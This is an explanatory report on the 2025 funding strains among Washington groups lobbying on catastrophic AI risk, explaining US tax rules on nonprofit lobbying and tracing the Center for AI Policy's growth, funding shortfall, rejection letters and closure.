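# Funding Strains and Closures among Washington Groups Warning of Catastrophic AI Risk, 2025

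## The groups, their funders and the rules on lobbying money

A handful of nonprofit groups, most of them small and most founded in 2023 or later, ask the US Congress to guard against catastrophic AI risk, meaning the risk that advanced AI causes mass death, lasting loss of human control or human extinction. They depend on donations from a small number of people and institutions. In 2025 several of the groups ran short of money, and one of them, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), stopped work.

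These groups try to influence legislators mainly through direct and grassroots advocacy. Direct advocacy, or direct lobbying, means meeting legislators or their staff to ask for particular laws. Grassroots advocacy means getting members of the public to press their own legislators. US tax law treats both as lobbying, and the amount a group may do depends on the section of the tax code that covers it. Donors to a 501(c)(3), or charity, can deduct their gifts from taxable income, but the law limits the charity's lobbying and bars it from supporting candidates. A 501(c)(4), or social welfare group, may lobby without limit and do some election work, but its donors get no deduction.

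### The groups

In its launch announcement, *Introducing the Center for AI Policy and we're hiring*, CAIP proposed a federal authority that would monitor AI hardware, license advanced systems and hold emergency powers to shut down development of the most capable ones. Developers would also face strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, for extreme harms. CAIP was a 501(c)(4), and on its *2024 Democratic National Convention* page it told donors that this status meant their gifts would have more influence on policy but would not be tax-deductible.

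Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), also a 501(c)(4), has a much wider remit, covering present harms from AI, emerging risks and national security. Brad Carson, a former congressman, and Eric Gastfriend, a technology entrepreneur, founded it in late 2023 and launched it publicly in March 2024 with *Announcing Americans for Responsible Innovation* (2024). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the 501(c)(4) sister of a charity, the Center for AI Safety (2025). It focuses more on national security than ARI does, and its priorities include chip manufacturing, computing hardware security and preventing malicious use.

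The AI Policy Network (AIPN) talks to lawmakers about loss of control of AI more openly than most groups do. *Support the AI Policy Network for AGI preparedness lobbying*, a 2025 appeal for donations by its chief operating officer, Jeffrey Starr, describes over two dozen private events in a year, typically dinners, with key members of Congress. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.) AIPN is a 501(c)(4), and its executive director also runs a charity, the AI Policy Institute, which polls Americans on AI. Thomas Larsen, a co-founder of CAIP, guides AIPN's legislative strategy, so AIPN has some of CAIP's experience to draw on now that CAIP has closed.

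Encode began in July 2020, when Sneha Revanur, its president, was in high school. It works in state capitals and in Washington, where much of its staff is based; two of its lawyers came from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Encode credits its two co-executive directors with helping to defeat a federal measure that would have blocked state AI laws. PauseAI US, which campaigns for an international treaty to pause development of the most advanced AI, relies most on the public. It reports over 50 local groups in 25 states, 194 meetings with lawmakers and more than 5,000 calls and emails to them. It says 500 calls from its supporters helped defeat the same measure. Both groups may well have helped, but neither claim establishes whether the measure would have failed without them.

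The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, is the oldest of the seven groups. It lobbies in Washington and is the only one of the seven that is also a significant grantmaker, with its own money to give.

### The funders and whose money they direct

An institutional funder employs or appoints people to choose grants, unlike a person who gives directly. The largest in AI safety is Open Philanthropy, which began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Most of the money it directs still comes from Tuna and Moskovitz.

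Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, so its grant decisions from 2024 and most of 2025 were made under the old name. The change accompanied an effort to advise more donors. Coefficient Giving (2025) put its total giving with Good Ventures at over $4 billion, and said it had directed over $100 million from other donors in 2024 and more than double that in 2025. The growth in outside money may have changed less for AI groups than the totals suggest, since the two pooled funds with dollar figures in the announcement are for lead poisoning ($125 million) and for economic growth and scientific progress ($120 million). Coefficient Giving also lists "many types of advocacy" among the things that markets and governments underfund, saying that the benefits are diffuse and hard to turn into revenue.

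The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) mainly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and an early investor in the AI companies DeepMind and Anthropic. Tallinn, who also co-founded FLI, appoints other people to evaluate the applications. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs funds for them. Open Philanthropy gave it early operating support. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) pools gifts from many donors, and a small team of grant managers chooses the recipients. Macroscopic Ventures, formerly Polaris Ventures, is a smaller grantmaker and investor with an interest in AI risk.

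The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gets its money largely from Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who co-created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. In 2021 he made it a major gift without conditions. FLI's *Finances* page describes part of this gift as an endowment that guarantees the institute's independence, and counts more than 1,800 other donations since the institute's first years. The endowment gives FLI an advantage over groups that must raise money again every year. FLI's grants to other groups also come largely from Buterin's gift.

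These funders are therefore less separate than their names suggest. Most of their money very likely comes from the fortunes of Tuna and Moskovitz, Tallinn, and Buterin, and they are linked by shared founders and by grants to one another.

Outsiders can check more of what Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) says about its donors than of what the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) said about its own. ARI's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* lists Coefficient Giving, Omidyar Network, Inclusive Abundance Action and ARI's two founders among the group's supporters, and rules out money from for-profit corporations and from outside the United States. CAIP described its backers as mainly individuals, several of whom had made money in the dot-com boom or at hedge funds, and withheld most of their names to protect their privacy. It did disclose seed money through an organisation that Tallinn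 sponsored, and it refused funds from companies that design or build AI.

### What counts as lobbying

The tax definition of lobbying covers only some conversations with Congress about AI. Under the US Internal Revenue Service's *Instructions for Schedule C (Form 990)* (2025), a conversation with a legislator or aide is direct lobbying only if it refers to specific legislation and reflects a view on it. Specific legislation includes bills before a legislature and any particular proposal that the group supports or opposes. An appeal to the public is generally grassroots lobbying only if it also encourages people to act, for instance by giving a legislator's phone number or supplying a petition.

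Nonpartisan research generally does not count as lobbying, even if it argues for a position, as long as it presents the facts fully enough for readers to form their own view. Answering a committee's written request for technical advice is not direct lobbying either. A charity can therefore brief congressional staff all year on how an AI system might escape human control without using any of its lobbying allowance. It is lobbying if it gives them a draft licensing bill and asks for their support.

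### The limit for charities, worked through

The IRS judges a charity's lobbying by one of two tests. The default "substantial part" test sets no numerical limit. The IRS looks at all the circumstances, including the time that paid staff and volunteers devote to lobbying, and a charity that lobbies too much in a single year may lose its tax exemption. A charity that wants more certainty can file a short form to elect the "expenditure test" under section 501(h) of the tax code, which sets a dollar limit.

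The limit is a percentage of what the charity spends on its exempt purposes in the year. That figure includes the lobbying itself and a share of overhead, but not the cost of a separate fundraising unit. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) gives the formula: 20 percent of the first $500,000, 15 percent of the second, 10 percent of the third and 5 percent of everything above that, up to a ceiling of $1 million. For a charity that spends $1.6 million a year, the sum is:

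$100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + (5% × $100,000) = $230,000

The table in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the same limit with a simpler formula, $225,000 plus 5 percent of the amount over $1.5 million. Grassroots lobbying is capped at a quarter of the limit, here $57,500. The same calculation gives the following limits for charities of other sizes.

| Yearly spending | Limit on all lobbying | Most that may go to grassroots lobbying | Limit as a share of spending |
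|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $60,000 | $15,000 | 20% |
| $1,000,000 | $175,000 | $43,750 | 17.5% |
| $1,600,000 | $230,000 | $57,500 | 14.4% |
| $3,870,000 | $343,500 | $85,875 | 8.9% |
| $17,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $250,000 | 5.9% |

The $3.87 million in the table is the AI Policy Institute's base budget for 2026, according to *Support the AI Policy Institute for AGI preparedness polling and education*, a crowdfunding appeal on Manifund. If the institute elected the expenditure test and its whole budget counted toward the calculation, it could spend about $343,500 on lobbying. The rest would have to go to polling, research and education.

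A charity that exceeds its lobbying limit pays a 25 percent tax on the excess. If the $1.6 million charity spent half its budget, $800,000, on direct lobbying, it would be $570,000 over the limit and would owe $142,500. It might survive that once, but it would lose its tax exemption if its lobbying spending averaged more than 150 percent of the limit, or about $345,000 a year, over four years. The IRS does not allow a charity that lost its status through lobbying to become a 501(c)(4) social welfare group.

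Charitable status is close to unworkable for a group that mainly lobbies for legislation. A budget of $230,000 might pay for two experienced lobbyists and their overheads. The grassroots limit looks even tighter, but under the expenditure test it applies only to spending. An unpaid volunteer who phones a congressional office costs the charity almost nothing, so a volunteer network could generate many calls within $15,000. Those volunteer hours would count against a charity that had stayed under the substantial part test.

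### Why money for 501(c)(4)s is harder to find

A 501(c)(4) has none of these limits, and lobbying may be its primary activity. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, it may lobby as much as it likes and may also take part in election campaigns, as long as campaigning is not its primary activity. It may owe tax on its campaign spending.

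For an individual who pays the top federal income tax rate of 37 percent, a $100,000 gift to a charity costs about $63,000 after the deduction. The same gift to a 501(c)(4) costs the donor the full $100,000 because it is not deductible as a charitable contribution.

Many institutions cannot easily fund these groups. The Code of Federal Regulations imposes an excise tax on any lobbying expenditure by a private foundation, without the allowance that public charities get. A foundation can still support a 501(c)(4)'s research or educational work if it supervises how the group uses the money, but these groups most need money for lobbying.

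Donor-advised funds face a similar barrier. A donor pays money into an account at a sponsoring charity, takes the deduction at once and recommends grants later. The Long Island Community Foundation's *Grants and Other Distributions from Donor-Advised Funds* explains that grants from these accounts to most bodies other than public charities incur an excise tax unless the sponsor exercises extra oversight. The Council on Foundations' *Taxable Distributions for Donor-Advised Funds* calls this oversight "expenditure responsibility". The tax is 20 percent of the grant, under OpenJurist's text of *26 U.S.C. § 4966*, and the sponsor pays it, which gives sponsors a good reason to refuse such grants. Employer matching schemes depend more on company policy than on tax law, but many match only gifts to charities.

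Lobbying money therefore has to come from individuals who will give out of taxed income, or from the few institutions with a suitable legal vehicle. Starr wrote that all of AIPN's 501(c)(4) revenue over the previous twelve months had come from individual donors. ARI's donor list shows that institutions can fund a 501(c)(4) when they want to. AIPN's director and the Center for AI Safety partly get around the constraint by running a charity alongside a 501(c)(4). The charity takes tax-deductible gifts and pays for polling or research, which leaves the scarcer 501(c)(4) money for lobbying.

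Tax law probably does not explain all of the funders' reluctance. In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, an appeal to voters in an online poll that allocates donations, Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, described it as a political organisation that many common charitable funding sources exclude. Yet the donation site Every.org lists PauseAI US as a 501(c)(3), to which foundations and donor-advised funds can give in the ordinary way. If it already had that status when Elmore wrote, some funders were avoiding it because its work was political rather than because of its tax status.

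### Washington in early 2025

The groups were also asking for binding rules at a bad time. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had required developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, and Republicans now controlled both chambers of Congress. Enthusiasm for strict rules had begun to fade in both parties before the election. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, a Politico article, described a loosely coordinated campaign against such rules, led by IBM and Meta and including the chipmaker Nvidia and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It gave the example of Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had said he was "freaked out" by the most advanced AI systems but a year later, as co-chair of the House task force on AI, was unconvinced that Congress had to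 crack down on them. Politico had also covered the safety side's funding. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, so a new group meeting with congressional offices about human extinction in 2025 could expect questions about its funding.

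## The Center for AI Policy's own account of its closure

Two people who worked at CAIP wrote most of the public record of its closure. Executive director Jason Green-Lowe published an appeal for money in May 2025, about a month before the group stopped most of its work, and debated it with readers. Research fellow Tristan Williams published a post-mortem that September.

Green-Lowe and Williams both lost their jobs when the money ran out. They knew CAIP's staffing, budget and dates firsthand and had little reason to misstate them. They knew much less about why funders refused, because Green-Lowe knew only what funders chose to tell him and Williams had little to do with fundraising. Green-Lowe was also asking for money when he wrote, so he had reason to present the team as effective and blame others for the crisis. Williams no longer had a job to save, but was still arguing that advocacy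 deserved more money and hoped someone would found a successor. Because both had reason to make CAIP's work look good, their admissions of error deserve more weight than their praise for it.

### From four volunteers to ten staff

CAIP started in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics, according to Green-Lowe. Its launch announcement named Thomas Larsen as chief executive, Green-Lowe as legislative director and Jakub Kraus as chief operating officer. Its first money came from private donors and Lightspeed Grants, which was probably the Tallinn-sponsored organisation that CAIP elsewhere credited with its seed funding. The group already called itself "funding constrained" and could not say how many people it could hire.

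CAIP's early finances were nonetheless healthy. Impala, a database of nonprofit organisations, lists revenue of $673,200 and expenses of $301,500 for its first filing period, which began in June 2023, leaving net assets of $371,700. If the period covered a full year, CAIP was spending about $25,000 a month and had enough money to operate for nearly fifteen more months at that rate. At the rate it was spending by early 2025, the same sum would have lasted less than three months.

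Most of the people who started the group soon left. CAIP made its first few professional hires in winter 2023, and much of the volunteer team quit shortly afterwards. Larsen left in spring 2024, less than a year after co-founding the organisation. Green-Lowe took over as director while still drafting CAIP's model legislation and reviewing other people's bills. He also wrote every fundraising application until October 2024, when CAIP got a director of development. The team reached its full size of ten only in January 2025. Green-Lowe put its average size over the group's life at about six full-time equivalents.

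In 2024, money seemed easier to find than staff. Green-Lowe estimated that it took him about 80 hours to identify and recruit an employee and about one hour to raise the money for a year of that person's salary. Several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call. He tried offering lower salaries, but the applicants tended to have "serious and obvious problems".

By the end of 2024, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) had secured enough funding to last through the first quarter of 2025, according to *Support CAIP's Advocacy Work in 2025*, its crowdfunding appeal on Manifund. It had recently received a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), and its new development director was working on a plan to find more sources of funding. With eleven days to go, the appeal was still $20,000 short of its minimum. CAIP nevertheless went on to fill its remaining posts.

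### The money in May 2025

Green-Lowe put the least that CAIP needed to keep its existing team at about $1.6 million a year, or $133,000 a month. It held about $150,000 in cash:

$150,000 ÷ $133,000 per month ≈ 1.1 months

In practice CAIP had even less time, because it owed its staff for unused leave and needed to pay someone to close the corporation properly. Green-Lowe therefore expected to lay off the whole team at the end of May. Events took about 3 percent of the budget, office space 2 percent and other administration 2 percent. The remaining 93 percent or so went to salaries and health insurance, or roughly $149,000 for each of the ten staff. Green-Lowe described the salaries as well below the market rate for people with their experience in Washington.

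CAIP's income fell far short of this. That same month it launched another Manifund appeal, for a three-month project on chemical and biological weapons made with the help of AI. *Support CAIP's 3 Month Project on Reducing Chem Bio AI Risk* listed $288,000 from SFF, $250,000 from one private donor and $7,000 in smaller gifts over the previous twelve months. The total, $545,000, was about a third of the minimum budget, and nearly 99 percent of it came from two sources. Four months with ten staff would have used up almost all of it, so savings must have paid for much of the rest of the year. The application gave CAIP's annual budget as $1.8 million, which is compatible with Green-Lowe's lower figure because that was a bare minimum, with no raises and no hires beyond a replacement for the departing communications director.

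Green-Lowe wrote that funding "suddenly dropped by over 50%" in 2025. He gave no dollar totals, and CAIP's published figures suggest that the decline began earlier and was less sudden than it seemed to him. He wrote that several donors gave six-figure sums in 2024, but the application lists only one private gift of that size in the twelve months to May 2025. If both statements are complete, most of the 2024 gifts arrived before about May of that year. Private giving would then have fallen by mid-2024, around the time Larsen left and while CAIP was still hiring, with the SFF grant covering part of the gap. This inference is tentative because it rests on two brief statements, and CAIP may have left some gifts off its list.

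Green-Lowe said that CAIP's reputation among AI safety funders had "quietly plummeted". He had approached eight institutions and individuals, including Open Philanthropy and Longview Philanthropy, and they gave only general reasons for refusing. He denied that this was a failure of planning, because he had sized the team in 2024 to match the funding that seemed available. Williams defended him, writing that it would have been hard to predict a swing from eager six-figure gifts to widespread rejection within a year. This defence is only partly convincing. The refusals may well have surprised Green-Lowe, but CAIP filled its last posts after telling donors that it had secured money only until about March. It would have been safer to leave those posts empty until a large grant for 2025 had come through.

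### Five possible grants

CAIP had no guaranteed income. Green-Lowe listed five possible sources of significant funding before the end of 2025, all with serious problems.

| Possible source | Obstacle | When money might come |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Extremely competitive | Decision in June |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | New limits on grants to 501(c)(4) groups | Probably September or October |
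| Siegel Foundation | Early talks only; no agreement to accept an application | Towards the end of 2025, if at all |
| A private donor | Pledge was for a sister charity still awaiting approval from the IRS | No date |
| Manifund appeal | Dozens of competing projects | Only if pledges reached $50,000 |

Even if all five came through with close to the most he could reasonably hope for, they would barely cover the year's costs and leave nothing for 2026. Timing was as much of a problem as the amounts. Keeping the full team from the start of June to the end of September would have cost about $532,000. An SFF grant equal to what it had given over the previous year would then have covered roughly two more months. Someone would have had to fund the summer without knowing whether other funders would cover the autumn.

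The sister charity might have helped more than its place in the list suggests. In the comments on *Please Donate to CAIP*, the copy of the appeal on the discussion site LessWrong, Green-Lowe wrote that a charity could carry out about 40 percent of CAIP's work. On a budget of $1.6 million, that is $640,000 a year, which foundations and donor-advised funds could have supported without the barriers to funding lobbying. But CAIP was almost two years old, and the IRS had still not approved the charity's application. Manifund, itself a charity, offered in the same discussion to commit at least $50,000 of the limited amount it could pass to 501(c)(4) groups, but it was unsure whether it could handle the $400,000 that CAIP hoped to raise for the weapons project.

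### Why the team did not shrink

Green-Lowe argued that CAIP, with one month's money left, could not cut staff and still pursue its mission. It had two lobbyists for 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees, and with only one it would have lost regular contact with important offices. The lobbyists needed a policy expert and a technical expert to support them. They also needed an organiser to recruit members of the public, another to build relationships with industry and professional groups, and a communications director. Together with an executive and someone to run operations, these roles made up nine of CAIP's ten posts.

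He had some experience to support this. When CAIP had tried to do without some of these roles, congressional offices asked which part of the public it represented and whom it had consulted about its legislation, and it lost credibility when it had no persuasive answer. Dropping the part-time junior research fellow would have saved little. Dropping the fundraiser seemed short-sighted, since a good one usually brings in more than their salary. Williams similarly argued that a lobbying group may need a wider range of skills than a research group before it can work at all.

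The Center for AI Policy's (CAIP) history counts against the strong form of the argument. For most of its first year it had five or fewer full-time employees, and Green-Lowe told donors that a team averaging about six had achieved a lot. In the weapons-project application, CAIP warned that without more money it would have to "downsize" and slow its operations, so it had evidently considered continuing at a smaller size.

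At about $160,000 per person with overheads, the $545,000 CAIP raised in the previous twelve months would have supported three or four people, fewer than it had when it began. By May it was too late for a moderate cut, since the $150,000 in reserve would have kept a team of five going for little more than two months. A smaller team in late 2024 could have made the money last longer, giving CAIP more time to wait for SFF and the IRS.

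### The public appeal and the shutdown

Green-Lowe posted the appeal on LessWrong and on the Effective Altruism Forum, another discussion site, as the first of a planned six essays on funding for AI advocacy. He eventually wrote seven. On the LessWrong copy, *Please Donate to CAIP (Post 1 of 7 on AI Governance)*, one reader reported giving $10,000 and another $30,000. Together these gifts paid for about nine days of operations. CAIP's website accepted up to $10,000 at a time, so covering a year would have taken 160 gifts of that size.

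The large fundraising target and short deadline also discouraged people who liked the group. The donor who gave $10,000 worried that CAIP might close anyway, making the gift useless, and that a group unable to shrink might always struggle to raise enough. Another reader found the proposals compelling but would not give alone, because relationships in Washington take years to produce results and a donation would do much more good if CAIP survived. That reader wanted donors to pay only once pledges reached a certain total. Manifund's appeal worked that way, but its $50,000 threshold would cover less than two weeks of CAIP's budget.

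Another commenter under the LessWrong post warned of "major adverse selection" in funding an organisation that all the other major funders had passed over. The commenter argued that funders typically have private information and strong reasons not to publish their criticisms, and that political advocacy can do real harm if a group does it badly. The commenter did not claim to know of any particular fault in CAIP. The argument is sensible for a single donor, but in a small field, smaller donors may treat a few large funders' unexplained refusals as evidence and decline too, even if the large funders had weak reasons or relied on one another's opinions. Green-Lowe replied that he would probably have accepted the funders' judgement if someone had told him whom CAIP had offended or why its proposals were unrealistic, but nobody had given him such details.

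Readers also asked why the appeal came so late. One complained that few of CAIP's staff had posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, that outsiders could not easily verify its achievements, and that the group had in effect made a new account and asked for $1.6 million. Green-Lowe conceded that CAIP perhaps should have posted earlier. He explained that he had not considered the general public a promising source of large sums and had turned to it as a last resort when institutional funding unexpectedly ran out. He denied that CAIP had kept quiet about its work, pointing to its weekly newsletter, annual report for donors and regular public events. In March 2024, he had also sent the same reader a 15-page estimate of how far CAIP had reduced the risk of catastrophe.

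His explanation mostly fits the order of events, although CAIP had already asked the public for help on Manifund in late 2024, in much calmer language. The charge of silence seems unfair with regard to donors. But Williams, too, thought that CAIP should have engaged more with these online communities. Williams thought the extra donations might not have been enough, but that CAIP might have heard people's doubts about it in time to answer them.

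Kraus told subscribers in *AI Policy Weekly #77*, the last issue of CAIP's newsletter, that the group was closing for lack of funding, though new donations might revive it. Staff had spent their final normal week finishing projects, including an estimate of what CAIP's model legislation would cost the government and private companies. CAIP announced on its donation page that it had ceased most active operations as of June 2025 and laid off most of its staff. It kept a small reserve to review important federal bills in confidence and support its network of student groups. To restart, it would need about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or $900,000. That monthly rate equals the full $1.8 million annual budget, so CAIP still had no plan to return as a smaller organisation.

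*The moratorium fight continues*, an issue of the AI newsletter Transformer, reported the closure in one line and gave the same cause. It probably relied on CAIP's own announcement, so it adds little independent confirmation. The line above it reported that a new AI safety advocacy group, the Alliance for Secure AI, had officially launched, so at least some donors were still willing to pay for advocacy when CAIP closed.

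### Hiring, direction and Larsen's departure

Green-Lowe attributed the closure mainly to the funders. Williams agreed that the immediate cause was a lack of money but gave much more weight to CAIP's own mistakes. Several people familiar with AI safety funding had changed Williams's mind during the drafting of the post-mortem. They attributed the trouble mainly to shortcomings specific to CAIP rather than to general opposition to advocacy.

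Several people told Williams that CAIP's most significant mistake was probably hiring too quickly. Some employees did not suit their roles, and the team lacked certain skills, including technical expertise. A reorganisation helped, but some people remained in jobs that did not match their backgrounds. CAIP also lacked a clear direction. Staff disagreed about how to pursue the mission, and Williams wrote that this weakened the group's advocacy and contributed to two founding members leaving early. Williams would not blame a funder for counting that against CAIP.

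Green-Lowe's account of the hiring is more consistent with this than it first appears. He too described recruiting people as quickly as he could find them, although 80 hours per hire suggests some care, and he said each member of the government relations team had at least a decade of experience on Capitol Hill. In a separate online discussion, he argued that small organisations with uncertain futures gain little from perfecting their recruitment, because they may make only one or two hires before the money runs out. That is a fair point about costs, but it also suggests how a group with little funding left could end up with the mismatches that Williams described.

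Williams is a better source on these internal problems than on funders' opinions, which the post-mortem reports second-hand. An employee had no obvious reason to invent problems that reflect badly on their own organisation. But Williams named no unsuitable appointment and no decision that went wrong as a result, so outsiders cannot tell whether these were serious failures or the ordinary troubles of a young group. None of the people Williams consulted argued that CAIP had done more harm than good.

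Green-Lowe gave two rather different accounts of Larsen's departure. When a reader first asked why donors had refused to fund CAIP, he mentioned the departure as one possible factor. As he understood it, Larsen had found political change harder than expected and thought CAIP too weak to succeed in the short time left before superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Larsen also preferred research, long-form writing and forecasting to CAIP's daily work. Green-Lowe accepted that the departure counted against CAIP but thought institutions should not treat it as decisive. He agreed that CAIP would most likely fail, but thought the attempt worthwhile because so much was at stake.

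Later, replying to another reader, Green-Lowe endorsed a stronger claim, that Larsen had lost interest mostly for private reasons and that funders had relied far too heavily on this. He now called it one of the most important parts of the story. The two comments are hard to reconcile, because a funder would want to know about a founder's doubts that an organisation can succeed, while private reasons would reveal little about the organisation. Green-Lowe cited no funder who had given Larsen's exit as a reason. The theory does fit the apparent decline in private gifts from mid-2024, and one reader guessed that CAIP had raised money easily at first because people in AI safety knew and trusted Larsen.

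A team member whom Williams quoted anonymously had left for reasons that overlap with these. This person had become less hopeful about passing significant legislation in the next few years, and also cited a lack of excitement about the team, which Green-Lowe's account of Larsen does not mention.

### Telling Williams's three explanations apart

Williams offered three possible explanations for the loss of funding: CAIP was not very effective, funders set too high a bar for advocacy, or the funding system has a structural bias towards research. Williams thought the truth was probably some mixture of the three.

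Williams at first assumed that funders broadly opposed advocacy, but came to think that most would support it and that very few groups could meet their standard. Funders seemed to worry that a mediocre group might use up the little time congressional staff have for AI safety, crowding out a better one. They also seemed to worry that advocacy can backfire by locking in a bad law or making AI safety a partisan cause. Williams doubted the first argument, because a staffer who becomes interested in AI may well take more meetings about it. Williams found the risk of backfiring more persuasive and thought it justified a fairly high standard, but not one as high as funders had set.

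The case for structural bias rests on Williams's rough counts. Major funders employed about four times as many academic researchers as advocacy experts, and the field had more than ten training programmes for researchers but none that led directly into advocacy. Williams also argued that funders favour applicants who can show immediate, concrete results, but this argument fits CAIP poorly. Green-Lowe could point to hundreds of meetings and publications, though not to an enacted law.

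The refusals alone don't show whether CAIP was a weak applicant or the funders' standard was very high, because either could lead to a refusal. If CAIP was simply weak, the funders that turned it down should have supported similar groups that spoke openly about extinction and asked for binding law at about the same time. Open Philanthropy did fund Americans for Responsible Innovation, but that group covers a much wider range of AI issues, so the different outcomes might reflect CAIP's message as easily as its management. SFF's evaluators did back CAIP, which suggests it was not simply weak.

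If the bar was too high, funders' records would show that they rejected advocacy groups with leaders and track records that would have won a research group a grant. If the problem was structural bias, a group with both a charity and a 501(c)(4) would find the charity much easier to fund, even if the same people ran both, and funders would approve more advocacy after hiring staff with political experience. CAIP might have provided a small test of this if the IRS had approved its charity in time.

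Williams described the high bar and the structural bias as lasting features of AI safety funding, so they cannot by themselves explain why CAIP raised money easily in early 2024 but hardly at all in 2025. Funders may have thought less of CAIP after its founders left, or less of lobbying after the change of government in Washington.

CAIP also needed more than five times as much money for 2025 as the roughly $300,000 it spent in its first filing period. A few enthusiastic individuals could fund the smaller organisation, but the larger one may have needed institutions, so barriers to institutional funding that had hardly mattered before now mattered. If so, CAIP's mistakes and the funders' reluctance both contributed to the closure, because the group grew beyond what its private donors would pay for and no institution would make up the difference. This explanation fits the published dates and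 sums better than a sudden loss of reputation does, though only a donor-by-donor list of the gifts CAIP received in 2024 could confirm it.

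## The rejection letters and the funders' reasons

In June 2025, just after the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) stopped work, Green-Lowe published the replies he had received from five institutional funders: Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and Macroscopic Ventures. He withheld the names of nearly all the grantmakers involved. He had sent the five funders an advance copy a week earlier, and several people corrected factual errors, so he probably quoted the letters accurately. But he chose what to publish, and he only paraphrased some conversations.

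A funder who turns down a struggling group also has good reason to be brief and kind. Luke Muehlhauser, whose team at Open Philanthropy handled AI governance and policy, warned readers of a discussion forum not to infer motives from refusals. He said most of the guesses he had seen about why Open Philanthropy declined something were wrong.

### The five replies

Open Philanthropy gave the fullest explanation, after several months of exchanges. It highly regarded CAIP's policy thinking but concluded that the difference the group made, compared with what would have happened without it, did not clear an "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4) advocacy groups. The bar was high because such groups raise "heightened sensitivities" and because their tax treatment makes donors' money scarce. Open Philanthropy saw strengths in CAIP's work drafting detailed policy, educating policymakers and, early on,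 building grassroots support, but noted that an ordinary charity could do all of these. It doubted CAIP's "political aptitudes" and found its lobbying record better than it had first thought but still too weak.

Green-Lowe objected that the letter contained no scores, benchmarks or numbers. He could match it to at most three of the six considerations Open Philanthropy publishes for AI governance grants, which are the applicant's theory of change, track record, strategic judgement and awareness of risks, and the project's cost-effectiveness and scale. He has a point about "political aptitudes", which could mean anything from having few political contacts to dealing badly with one of the parties.

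The letter is still more informative than he allowed. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, liked the part of CAIP's work that did not require 501(c)(4) status but had doubts about the rest. The sister charity still waiting for IRS approval would have housed much of the work Open Philanthropy praised. It did not promise to fund such a charity, but CAIP's legal form evidently counted against the group, as did its performance. The letter does not mention Larsen's departure, which Green-Lowe suspected had weighed heavily with funders, though a funder might well leave that out.

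Longview told CAIP that it would not be able to find donors for the group in the next few months, and probably not before the end of the year. After completing several other grant investigations and speaking to its most reliable donors, it had found more promising opportunities in AI policy than those donors could fund. It thought CAIP was doing good work and might recommend the group later. Longview advises donors, so its refusal was partly a forecast of what other people would fund. According to its website, its grant recommendations include quantitative predictions, and Green-Lowe reasonably asked whether it had made any before turning CAIP down.

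LTFF refused much earlier, in March 2024, and wrote in a form letter that it had too many applications to give feedback. CAIP was still raising money easily then. Trump's return to office was ten months away, so the change of government cannot explain this refusal. When Green-Lowe tried again a year later, his email to the fund's manager went to a spam folder.

At various times, Green-Lowe heard differing views from three other people at LTFF. One thought political advocacy unpromising in general and CAIP's results disappointing. Another knew too little about CAIP to have a strong opinion. The third feared that CAIP was publicly conflating two problems, unreliable AI in critical systems and AI that deceives people and then wipes them out, and that it would sacrifice honesty for influence. Green-Lowe cited three recent articles in which CAIP had written openly about existential risk, but got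 no direct answer. This concern may conflict with Open Philanthropy's. A group that talks to Congress only about extinction might reassure the LTFF manager but strike others as politically inept, so CAIP might have been unable to satisfy both by changing its message.

SFF did fund CAIP, so SFF's negative comments came from the less keen evaluators. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), twelve "recommenders" assessed applications for Jaan Tallinn that year, and six of them agreed to be named. Tallinn has explained that the process adds up the recommenders' estimates of how valuable each further sum would be to each applicant. It therefore has no hard line between acceptance and refusal, and an applicant with a few strong supporters can get a moderate grant.

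The comments that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) passed on to CAIP were anonymous. One recommender admitted they were not a Washington insider and had mostly deferred to people who were. Another had found more excellent US policy groups than there was room to fund. Some thought other groups had caused more policy changes but did not say which ones. Money was tight. SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) put the round at $19.86 million and recommended more grants in the hope that other donors would fund them.

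Macroscopic wrote only that it had discussed CAIP with some of its grantmaking advisers and decided against a grant.

Several funders relied on other people's opinions in making these decisions. Longview asked its donors, Macroscopic asked its advisers, and an SFF recommender relied on contacts in Washington. If some of them consulted the same people, CAIP's many refusals reflect fewer separate judgements than it seems. Green-Lowe claimed, based on private conversations, that many of the outside advisers were quite junior, such as first-time congressional fellows new to Washington. He did not show that any of them had advised on CAIP.

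Other applicants had similar trouble getting explanations. Apart Research, a group that works on technical AI safety, wrote that it had been unlucky with the depth of Open Philanthropy's reviews and had missed chances to answer the funder's doubts. A senior director at the Brookings Institution with over 15 years in public advocacy told Green-Lowe that Open Philanthropy had turned down his AI safety communications project after weeks of negotiation and had given no detailed reason. Thin feedback is therefore weak evidence of what funders thought of CAIP in particular.

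### The argument for a high bar

No funder fully explained why advocacy should be held to a higher standard than research. The letters contain part of the explanation, and Williams pieced together more from conversations with people who knew the funders.

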